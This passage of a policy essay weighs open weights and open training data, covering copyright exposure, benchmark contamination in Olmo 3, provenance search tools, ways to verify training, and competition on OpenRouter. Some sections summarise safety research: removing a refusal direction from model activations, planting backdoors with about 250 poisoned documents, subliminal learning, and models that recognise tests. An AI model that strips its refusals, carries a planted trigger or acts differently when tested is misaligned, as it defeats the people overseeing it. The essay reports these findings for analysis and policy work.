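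Version 1.5, however, reuses the earlier list of opt-outs although its newest data dates from April 2026, so it may include sites that opted out in between. Opt-outs are harder to apply to images. For MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with pictures, keeping only sites with a known robots.txt record would have discarded about 96% of the data, so the team removed only the sites it knew had opted out, about 2%. Some other datasets record where an image is hosted but not which page it appeared on, so the team could not apply opt-outs to them.

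Xu and colleagues use a filter to remove personal information from the text. For images and audio, they mostly rely on whatever filtering the datasets' publishers did. They also leave about one token in fifty out of the loss, so the model gets no correction for those tokens, to make it harder for the model to memorise long passages word for word.

The team published the EU summary and, voluntarily, a document on copyright and transparency that follows the EU's code of practice. The team doesn't claim that either document satisfies the law. The summary has some careless gaps. The team answered "yes" on crawlers and gave no details, perhaps because it had downloaded images from links. It also entered "N/A" under model dependencies, although version 1.5 continues the training of version 1.0.

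The blank crawler section lowered the summary's grades. The AI Accountability Lab's August evaluation, *Apertus v1.5* (2026), gave the summary C for transparency and C+ for usefulness, while version 1.0 had earned A and A+. The lab's tracker now gives version 1.5 B+ and A+. These grades measure how well a developer fills in the form, and anyone who wants to inspect the data will learn more from Apertus's spreadsheet.

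### Disclosure makes copyright claims easier

Meta's early Llama models show why a lawyer might advise against disclosing training data. In February 2023, Meta published a paper that named the sources of the first model's training data, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. In July, three authors sued Meta, citing that paper. Later that month, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Outsiders can't tell whether the lawsuit was the reason Meta disclosed less.

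A public dataset makes such claims easier to make because anyone can search it. Zingg and colleagues add that more people will search it if a government or other prominent user adopts the model.

American judges have so far cared a great deal about where the data came from. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that Anthropic's library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 per book for about 500,000 books. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the Books3 case, mainly because the authors had not shown that the training harmed the market for their books. He suggested that authors with better evidence could often win.

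If a copyright case depends on where the developer got the works, publishing even a list of sources can be expensive. For most registered works, US law allows damages of at least $750 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful. At the $750 rate, damages for 500,000 books would total $375 million.

European courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can count as copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that the weights of Stability AI's image model were not an infringing copy. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because the models had memorised the lyrics. If higher courts adopt the Munich court's view, publishing weights could count as distributing copies, even if the developer keeps its training data secret.

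Openness sometimes helps the defence, though. A photographer sued LAION, a German non-profit, after it used his picture in compiling a public dataset of image links. A Hamburg court dismissed the claim in 2024 under an exception for scientific research. LAION gave the dataset away, which helped show that its purpose wasn't commercial.

### Personal data, licensed data and recipes

Web text contains many names, addresses and accounts of other people's lives. A developer that keeps its dataset private can remove a passage from future training runs when somebody complains, but if it has published the dataset, it can't delete the passage from copies other people have downloaded. Filters for personal information are good at finding regular patterns such as e-mail addresses, but much worse at recognising a forum post about a neighbour's illness.

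Developers usually can't release licensed data, because a publisher that sells access to its archive doesn't want others to get it for free. OpenAI mentions partnerships that may include archives and other material the public can't see. It couldn't publish this material without permission. It might still be able to name the partners, but the EU form doesn't require that.

Developers also want to keep useful knowledge from competitors. In its lawsuit, xAI called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI also says developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data. CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's work and personal information as its own trade secrets.

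A data recipe includes proportions and filters as well as a list of sources. The Apertus team tested new datasets by training a small model for 50,000 steps, with the candidate dataset making up 30% of the data in the last 10,000, and checking whether the model improved. It also published the proportions it chose, in which mathematics and code rise from 15% of the text-only data in the first two stages of training to 41% in the third. A competitor can copy these proportions without paying for the experiments. The argument for secrecy is therefore fairly strong for proportions and filters, but much weaker for the names of the sources, which are most of what the EU form requires.

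### Can developers do without secret data?

Zingg and colleagues write that legal uncertainty has already reduced the supply of open training data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, fits this. Its average score for large developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the weakest areas. (The researchers had changed the questions and added companies, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable.)

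Website owners are also restricting the use of their material. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, studied C4, a widely used collection of web text. In the year to April 2024, new restrictions covered about 5% of all the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sites. Developers who respect these restrictions are therefore losing good sources faster than they are losing web text overall.

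The loss in performance seems to depend on the subject. Members of the Apertus team trained models with 1.5 billion weights with and without data from the sites that had opted out. General knowledge hardly changed, but the models did worse on biomedical subjects when the data excluded major publishers. In a Norwegian study from 2024, adding copyrighted books and newspapers improved models overall, although fiction may have made them slightly worse. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models, for which the effect could be different.

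The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its academic partners released in June 2025, is the best evidence that developers can manage with open text. It contains 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or carries an open licence on the work itself, a stricter test than Apertus applies. The researchers trained two models with 7 billion weights each, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. These performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of mostly unlicensed text.

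But those Llama models date from 2023. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did much better. Openly licensed text seems good enough in quality but too scarce. Apertus, with 17 trillion tokens of text, falls somewhere in between. Xu and colleagues accept that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, but part of the gap must come from smaller budgets.

### Would a copyright safe harbour help?

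A safe harbour would protect developers from copyright damages if they disclosed their training data. It would remove the penalty for disclosure that the Open Source Initiative complains about, and reduce the reward a government would have to pay developers to disclose. Rights holders would also no longer have to sue to learn who had used their work.

Rights holders reply that under this arrangement they would learn of a loss instead of being paid for it. Few developers would keep buying licences if disclosure alone made copying legally safe. If developers had to publish the full dataset to qualify, they would also be giving the rights holders' books to everyone else.

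The UK government proposed a similar bargain in a consultation that opened in December 2024. Developers could train on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out, and in return they would be more transparent about their training data. Of those who answered the online survey, 3% supported this, and 88% wanted the law to require a licence in every case. The respondents chose to take part and many were creators, so the results don't measure public opinion, but they do suggest that rights holders would strongly oppose a safe harbour.

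Atkinson would limit the protection to non-commercial research, which avoids most of the damage to licensing. The protection could instead cover only punitive sums, so that developers still owe an ordinary licence fee, and exclude pirated copies altogether. This looks fairer, but it would be expensive for developers. HarperCollins reportedly got $5,000 per title for a three-year licence from one AI company in 2024. At that price, 500,000 books would cost $2.5 billion, more than Anthropic's settlement. A limited safe harbour would mainly help developers that had already avoided most of the contested material, such as the makers of Apertus. They may be the right ones to help, since they are the ones who disclose their training data.

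### Public datasets and confidential audits

A government could instead pay for data that is safe to publish. It would pay once and every developer could use the result, including those too small to negotiate licences. Licensing books would be expensive. At HarperCollins's price, the $152 million awarded to Ai2 would license about 30,000 titles, and permission to give the text away would cost more. It makes more sense to start with material that governments already control or that is out of copyright, such as laws, court rulings and digitised library collections. Apertus already uses Swiss case law and recordings of the European Parliament.

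Public datasets would help future models but wouldn't show what existing models were trained on. Developers of existing models could let an independent auditor search their training data in confidence. Similar inspections already happen in lawsuits. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection.

An auditor could look for pirated collections and personal information, and check whether the public summary is accurate. The developer wouldn't have to republish licensed archives or reveal its recipe. But the public would have to trust both the auditor and the developer's assurance that it had handed over everything. Other researchers also couldn't reuse the data.

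A novelist could find out whether her book was used in training without seeing the whole dataset. The developer could keep a searchable index of its training text and let people check whether a passage appears in it. An auditor would then only need to confirm that the index is complete. Storing and searching trillions of tokens costs money, and a match could lead to a lawsuit, so few developers are likely to offer this unless a law requires it or a government pays for it.

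## What can outsiders learn from the weights, and what more from the data?

With the weights, outsiders can examine a finished model in detail and test it as often as they like. With the training data, they can also investigate why the model behaves as it does and check whether the test questions were in that data. But no practical method yet lets an outsider confirm that a large model's weights came from the data its developer published, so open data helps outsiders find mistakes more than it helps them catch a developer who lies.

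### Research that needs only the weights

A researcher with the weights can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, then alter them and see how the answer changes. Tse and colleagues note that some research on how models work, and on making them behave as intended, needs this kind of access.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the average activations of 13 open-weight chat models on harmful requests with those on harmless ones. The difference was a single pattern that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing, and when they added it, the models refused harmless requests. Both attackers and defenders can use this result. Still, Zingg and colleagues credit research on open-weight models with much of what is known about the weaknesses of language models, including closed ones.

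A downloaded model also stays the same, so other people can repeat an experiment years later. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) builds on a study that gave 41 open-weight models a false-belief test. In this test, somebody moves an object while a character is out of the room, and the model has to work out where the character will look for it. Anyone can check the result by running the same 41 models again.

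Researchers don't need permission to test a downloaded model. Providers of closed models often forbid attempts to get around their safeguards and can suspend a researcher's account. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. This makes continued testing after release more important. Outsiders with the weights can do that testing, and can also search the model's activations for signs that it has recognised a test.

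### What checkpoints add

Much of the recent research on Ai2's OLMo 2 models relies on checkpoints from partway through training. These checkpoints show when a model learned something, which the final weights don't.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses a model's activations to predict activity in people's brains. It compares ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, ranging from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens into training. A difference between the left and right sides of the brain emerges in the predictions as the model learns the formal rules of language. The researchers chose OLMo 2 because they knew of no better open-weight model under 10 billion weights with enough checkpoints.

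OLMo 2 13B had been among the best of the 41 models in the false-belief research, so the researchers then tested its family at successive checkpoints, alongside Pythia models of similar size that had trained on about a tenth as much text. How much the models improved depended on both their size and the amount of text they had trained on.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracks social bias in the smallest OLMo 2 model and measures its general ability at 29 checkpoints. Its accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 24% before training to 36% after 960,000 steps, with most of the gain in the first third.

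None of these comparisons requires the training text. A company worried about copyright could therefore publish checkpoints with little legal risk beyond what it took by releasing the final weights, although competitors might learn something about how it trains its models. Few companies publish checkpoints, and asking for them may be a fairly undemanding request for a government to make.

### Finding the test questions in the training data

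A benchmark measures a model's ability only if the model wasn't trained on the questions. If the training data is secret, outsiders can look for suspicious behaviour, such as a model completing a test question from its first few words, but they can't search the data for the questions.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Ai2's Olmo 3 for questions from four benchmarks. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. To find reworded questions, they converted each piece of text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and looked for the closest matches. A language model then judged whether each match posed the same problem or gave away the solution. They compared its judgements with their own on 190 examples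 and concluded that it missed some duplicates, so their counts are probably too low.

At least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in data that Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. Ai2 had reported the model's score on that benchmark and has since fixed the error.

Reworded duplicates were even more widespread. The researchers found at least one for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Developers' usual filters look for matching strings of text, so they remove few of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 11%.

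To see how much duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model hadn't trained on. They then mixed reworded MuSR questions into other training data at a rate of about 4 in 10,000 items, their estimate of how often duplicates occur naturally. Accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points, in Olmo 3 and in two generations of Alibaba's Qwen.

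The researchers found no MuSR questions in the data they searched, so the experiment shows what that amount of duplication could do, not that Olmo 3's published scores are 10 points too high. The MBPP result also sounds worse than it is. One of the exercises is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain a function that does so. Having seen one is hardly cheating, but a high score on such exercises is weak evidence of how well a model handles an unfamiliar problem.

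The researchers needed only the weights for the Qwen experiment, because they could compare the same model with and without the added questions. They needed Ai2's data to find the ZebraLogic copies.

Better search tools will probably turn up more duplicates. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search engine that can search trillions of tokens and find matches even when the wording differs. In a check of seven benchmarks, it lists 36 examples that an exact search had missed.

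### Tracing an answer to its sources

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches an OLMo model's training data for passages that appear in its answers. The tool's index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows, so the program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the part left to search. For 4 trillion tokens, that takes about 42 steps. The tool then finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data and ranks the documents that contain them.

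Exact matching works well for quotations but badly for slightly altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it trailed a rival method by roughly 30 to 45 points on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. Even a perfect match shows only that the text was in the data, since the model may have learned the same fact from other pages.

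*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looks for the training examples that affect how much confidence a model expresses. It could search both the pretraining text and later training examples for the OLMo models, but the pretraining entry for Meta's Llama 3 is blank in its table of sources.

The search was imperfect even for OLMo 2. Indexing the whole corpus was too big a job, so the researchers used a public index of Dolma 1.7, an older Ai2 collection, although most of OLMo 2's training used a newer one, OLMo-Mix-1124. A government that pays for open data should probably pay for a searchable index too, because many people who want to check the data can't afford to build one.

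Researchers can also relate what a model learns to general patterns in its data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studies how models learn to answer questions such as which of two countries is larger. In controlled experiments, models learned in phases. In one phase, they relied on how often each name appeared in the training text, because a few names were very common and most were rare. The researchers then looked for the same phases in OLMo 2 models of four sizes, using 26 checkpoints of each. The smaller models didn't reliably learn the task, so most of the analysis uses the largest, which has 32 billion weights.

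Outsiders can measure some memorisation without the developer's data. A researcher who has the weights and a copy of a book can compute the probability that the model continues a passage exactly as the book does, by multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues did this in 2025 with passages of 50 tokens. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing the next passage word for word. A model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average to reach even odds over 50 tokens, so this result is very unlikely to be luck.

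But the test works only for books that somebody thinks to check. Researchers need a random sample of a model's training text to estimate what share of it the model has memorised. To judge whether a technique against memorisation works, they also need the data to tell whether a book was used in training but not retained, or was never used at all.

### Do open-weight developers disclose more?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how many of 100 kinds of information they disclosed, with one point for each. The average score fell to about 40 in this edition, the latest. The five companies that had published the weights of their main model averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight that had not.

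| Developer | Overall score | How it got its data | What the data contains and who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% |
| Average of the eight closed developers | 35 | 18% | 5% |

The open developers' lead depends heavily on IBM, without which their average falls to 39. The median open developer, DeepSeek, scores 32, while the closed developers' median is 37. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned their 20% in the last column by stating how much data they had used.

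Open developers average 80% on basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, against 13% for closed developers. Anyone who downloads the weights can work out most of these facts, so there is no point in an open developer hiding them. Publishing weights puts no such pressure on a company to describe its data. Consistent with this, Mozilla found that none of sixteen open releases came with a data recipe.

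Who a company sells to may affect its score more than whether it publishes weights. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and Writer keeps its model closed. A bank that builds a product on a model has good reason to ask where the training data came from, and it can choose another supplier if it doesn't like the answer.

The comparison is limited because it includes only five open developers and covers models from the first half of 2025. The index excludes non-profits and universities, so Ai2 and the makers of Apertus don't appear, and NVIDIA declined to take part. Companies that filled in their own reports also tended to score higher, and Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't fill in theirs. Still, nothing in the index suggests that rewarding companies for releasing weights alone would lead them to disclose their data. Wan and colleagues asked all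 13 companies how far their training data overlapped with the tests whose results they reported, and none adequately disclosed this.

### Why outsiders can't match weights to data

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the developers' report on Apertus 1.5, says that every claim in it can be traced to released material. Anyone can read the code and the list of datasets, and hashes can show that a downloaded file is the one the developer published. But outsiders can't check whether running that code on that data would produce the published weights.

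Users of open-source software can check that the program a developer distributes matches the published code by compiling that code in a controlled way and comparing the two programs bit by bit. Zingg and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for language models, for two reasons.

First, training isn't exactly repeatable. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If the processor adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Training uses thousands of processors that don't always finish in the same order, and each small difference affects every later step. An honest developer that trained the same model twice would almost certainly get two different sets of weights.

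Second, retraining is expensive. Training the larger Apertus 1.0 model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a rented processor performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour, one attempt costs about $9 million. The auditor would end up with a similar model with different weights, and no clear way to tell whether rounding or dishonesty caused the difference.

Even an auditor who was sure that the developer had used the published data would not know whether the data was safe. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, meaning that a trigger phrase makes it misbehave. About the same number worked for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights. For the largest, the planted text made up 0.00016% of the training data. The backdoor only made the models produce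 gibberish, and a more harmful one might need more documents. But an auditor could not realistically find a few hundred documents by reading trillions of tokens.

Automated searches don't solve this, because an attacker can disguise the planted text. Zingg and colleagues cite attacks that encrypt the hidden ability until the trigger appears, and others in which the harmful text never appears in the data. If somebody finds a planted document, the developer can plausibly reply that a stranger put it on the web.

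Text that another model generated is a further problem, because reading it may not reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), models picked up a preference for elephants by training on numbers that another model had generated, though a person could read every number without suspecting a connection to elephants. When the researchers used resampled versions of the number sequences, 5% to 36% of the effect survived, depending on which of four OLMo models they used.

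### Partial remedies

Zingg and colleagues review several ways of connecting weights to data. None is ready for frontier models.

Proof-of-learning is the most intuitive method. The developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. An auditor then repeats a few stretches of training and checks that the weights end up close to the next checkpoint. Repeating a thousandth of the Apertus run would cost about $9,000 instead of $9 million. But the auditor has to allow for rounding differences, and researchers have found ways to forge records that pass the check. An auditor who repeats only a few stretches is also much more likely to catch some kinds of dishonesty than others. If the developer used a secret collection of books throughout training, any stretch might reveal it. If it tampered with one stretch in a thousand, an auditor who repeated ten at random would have a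 1% chance of picking the one it tampered with.

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a developer prove mathematically that it did the calculation it describes, without having to reveal the data. Producing one for a large model is far too expensive for the developer.

Verifiable training removes the rounding differences, so an honest repeat of the training gives exactly the same weights. It has worked for OPEN-1B, a model with about a billion weights that John Donaghy and colleagues described in September 2026. The auditor still needs a great deal of computing power, and the method isn't yet efficient enough for frontier models.

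With attested training, nobody has to repeat the work:

1. The developer trains the model inside a protected part of the processor, which is designed to stop even the owner of the machine from interfering.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the training code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The code adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced.
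4. Anyone can compare the signed report with the published code, data and weights.

Users then have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer, and trust that nobody has broken the protection. So far, hardware limits have restricted attested training to fine-tuning and small models. Zingg and colleagues think these limits may soon matter less, since NVIDIA's newer processors also offer protected computing. Attested training is probably the most promising of the four methods, but it gives the public full assurance only if the developer publishes everything, since outsiders need the files to compare.

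All these methods check whether the developer used the published data, so a developer that trained on published data containing a backdoor would still pass. One proposal would make backdoors harder to plant. The developer publishes a hash of its dataset in advance, and a public source of random numbers determines which documents the model sees and in what order. A dishonest developer would then have to plant more documents to be confident that enough were chosen, which would make them easier to find.

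### What scrutiny is still worth

Zingg and colleagues' argument is strongest when a developer sets out to deceive, but most of what outsiders have found in open data so far looks like ordinary error. Ai2, for example, had no reason to want ZebraLogic's answers in its training data. Outsiders found them there and Ai2 corrected the mistake, and neither step required a cryptographic proof.

Finding problems in a published dataset is also stronger evidence than finding none. A developer gains nothing by adding test answers or pirated books to the data it publishes, so their presence is good evidence that the developer trained on them. Their absence is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a dishonest developer would have removed them before publishing. A government can therefore use open data to discover problems, but it shouldn't treat a clean search as proof that there were none.

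Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness deters dishonesty that outsiders are unlikely to detect. This is a fair point about a few planted documents, but it is less convincing for large omissions. A developer that publishes a false account of its data risks more than one that promised nothing, because a former employee or a lawsuit could later contradict that account.

Some checks don't require matching the weights to the data. Reviewers can read the training and loading code for malicious code, which has been found in some models on Hugging Face. They can also scan the weights for signs of a backdoor, though detectors often miss backdoors that have no trigger phrase. Scientific work such as the studies of OLMo checkpoints also needs less protection against fraud, since Ai2 has little apparent reason to fake how its models learn to compare countries.

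### Access for vetted researchers

A developer that doesn't want to publish its weights or data can let selected researchers examine them, a practice known as structured access. Like a confidential audit of training data, structured access can cover material the developer couldn't publish. But the researchers might also run experiments on the developer's computers and record the model's activations, under an agreement not to take files away.

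Private access can reach the most capable closed models, whose developers won't publish them for any reward a government is likely to offer. The developer can also end the access if something goes wrong, whereas it can't recall published weights. Zingg and colleagues suggest that private access, along with unannounced checks that the developer is serving the model it submitted, might be enough for a regulator that wants to approve models before release.

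An inspector who sees the weights and the data in a secure room is still no better able than the public to verify that the model was trained on that data, and part of the audit may cover material the developer never used. Zingg and colleagues warn that government approval could then inspire more trust than it deserves.

Structured access also lets the developer choose friendly researchers, refuse awkward questions or delay publication, and other scientists can't repeat the work unless they get access too. So far, companies haven't offered much. Five of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index said they gave outside researchers free credits to use their models, which is far less than access to weights or data. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they offered specialised access and roughly how many people had it. Voluntary cooperation can also fade. Fourteen companies submitted reports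 to the index in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, and one that declined said its team was too busy.

In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to academics studying misinformation left out about half of its American users. The academics had worked with the faulty data for a long time. The error came to light only because an Italian researcher noticed that the figures didn't agree with a report Facebook had made public.

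A government could give researchers a right to access so that they don't have to rely on companies' goodwill. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this for very large online platforms. A national regulator decides which researchers qualify and the platform has to provide the data, so the company can't choose who studies it. Extending such a right to AI developers would require secure facilities and regulators who understand the requests, and companies would probably resist, citing trade secrecy.

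A more modest step would be to protect people who test models without special access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a safe harbour for third-party evaluators, so that researchers who test a closed model in good faith and report the results responsibly would not have to fear a lawsuit. They would gain some of the freedom that published weights already provide, but they still couldn't see inside the model or search its training data.

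## Do open weights make the AI market more competitive?

Supporters say open weights also lower prices and increase competition. There is fairly good evidence that open weights give cheaper options to people who use or adapt models. They help much less with training a new model, which still takes more chips and money than most companies can get.

### How open weights lower prices

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, whereas only the developer of a closed model, or a partner it licenses, can sell access to that model. Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5, while 16 companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3.

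These hosts usually charge per million tokens. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a server costs $20 an hour and processes 100 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost the host $0.20. If one host charges $1, another can win its customers by charging $0.80, and the price will keep falling until it is not far above $0.20. Customers have little reason to stay with an expensive host, because every host runs the same weights. A heavy user can also rent a server and run the model without a host.

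None of that $0.20 pays for training. The developer of a closed model has to recover its training costs from customers, and it can charge well above its computing costs because nobody else sells the same model. But it can't charge much more than the price of an open model that does the job equally well. Open weights can therefore hold down the price of closed models too, although this is harder to observe.

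Extra sellers don't lower a model's price if its developer sets it. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, all at the same price. Nagle and Yue found that open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation. A model's size probably matters more, because it largely determines how much computing each token takes.

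### Prices and possible savings in 2025

Nagle and Yue took their price and usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from many companies through one account. From May to September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and earned 96% of the revenue. Their average price, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for models with published weights.

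The difference in quality was much smaller. Open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The average time an open model took to match the best closed model on that test also fell, from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

To estimate what customers could have saved, Nagle and Yue went through the closed models week by week and looked for an open model that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA by 75% to 67% and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2. They simulated moving all of a closed model's usage to the open model whenever they found one, which cut spending on OpenRouter by about 70%. They applied that percentage to an estimate of the whole market, $35.1 billion for 2025, and got unrealised savings of $24.8 billion.

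That number is very rough. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market at most, and its customers may differ from everyone else's. Benchmarks also miss things that businesses pay for, such as reliability or a supplier they can hold responsible. Some customers could have saved money just by moving to a newer closed model. And the simulation keeps prices fixed, whereas closed developers would probably have cut theirs before losing that many customers. (Nagle also works with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open models.)

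Most of customers' $24.8 billion gain would also have come out of closed developers' revenue. The economy as a whole would therefore have gained less than customers, and the closed developers would have had less to spend on their next models.

The actual savings from open models in 2025 were far smaller. Nagle and Yue estimate that people who used open models would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more if they had switched to closed ones. The problem that year was mostly a lack of demand. Companies had tuned their prompts to one model, hadn't noticed the alternatives, or wrongly believed that a Chinese model running on American servers would send their data to China. A government can't fix any of these problems by paying developers to publish more weights.

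Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a similar result on prices using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones that did equally well on benchmarks. Most firms still relied mainly on one model, although a growing share used several. Demirer and colleagues also estimated that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1% in the short run, so total spending hardly changes.

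### Usage in autumn 2026

Demand for open-weight models has since grown, at least on OpenRouter. Their share of the tokens processed there rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). OpenRouter attributes the increase to better open models and the growth of agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task. Agents repeatedly read the same files and instructions, so small differences in token prices add up.

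Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of spending. If that share also held in late November, a token from a closed model cost roughly ten times as much as one from an open model, up from about six times in summer 2025. Many customers now seem to use open models for bulk work and pay a large premium for closed ones when the task is hard or mistakes are expensive.

The average price per million tokens fell from $0.88 in early January 2026 to $0.14 in late November. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) gives OpenRouter's breakdown of the causes:

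- Reusing stored input, which hosts sell at a discount, accounts for 33% of the fall.
- Customers' move to cheaper open-weight models accounts for 28%.
- A larger share of input tokens, which cost less than output, accounts for 16%.
- New models with lower launch prices account for about 3%.

The second item is a large, real gain from open weights. But if open models were forcing closed developers to cut their prices, cheaper launches should have contributed more than 3%. The breakdown doesn't rule out such pressure, because closed developers might have charged even more without open rivals. Over the longer term, the price of a given level of ability has fallen about a thousandfold, according to a later paper by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, also called *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Better training methods and faster chips probably explain much of that fall, so it doesn't show how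 much open models push prices down.

Competition among hosts has grown, with 131 of them on OpenRouter, up from 78 a year earlier. Competition among the developers of open models is weaker. DeepSeek accounted for 46% of open-weight tokens over the year, and seven of the ten largest open-weight developers, with 83% of the tokens between them, are Chinese. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, hosts could keep selling its current models, but customers would have to look elsewhere for better ones.

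OpenRouter's sample leaves out most of the market. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that it excludes developers' own services, the large cloud platforms, consumer apps such as ChatGPT, and models that companies run on their own machines. The first three categories probably consist mostly of closed models, and the last consists of open ones.

OpenRouter's marketplace also attracts users who like to switch models. Its *LLM Rankings* show that Tencent's Hy4 flash lost 65% of its token volume in a single week in early December. A large bank is unlikely to change suppliers that quickly. Free offers also inflate some of the token counts. A free version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked ninth that week.

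Figures for large companies look very different. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for about 88% of US enterprises' use of models through programming interfaces. Neither source is neutral, since the article's author works for Reflection, which wants more support for open weights, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Menlo's estimate also dates from 2025, before most of the shift on OpenRouter. Even so, OpenRouter's 78% does not show that open models now dominate the market.

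### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

The House chairmen's investigation covers some use that OpenRouter can't track. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) describes three American companies that told the committees how they use Chinese open-weight models.

Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no contracts with Chinese developers and has paid them nothing, so its spending on AI is a poor measure of how much it relies on Alibaba.

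Open weights let a customer switch hosts without changing models, but switching to a different model can still be slow. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that is embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot. Of the three cases, this one best supports the view that open weights make the market more competitive. Cursor competes with coding tools from companies such as Anthropic, and Moonshot's weights let Anysphere offer its own model without training one from scratch. The public learned where the base model came from only after an independent developer identified it.

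The committees call the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The cases show that large American businesses trust open weights with real work, but not how much money the companies saved or what they would have used instead. The best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models.

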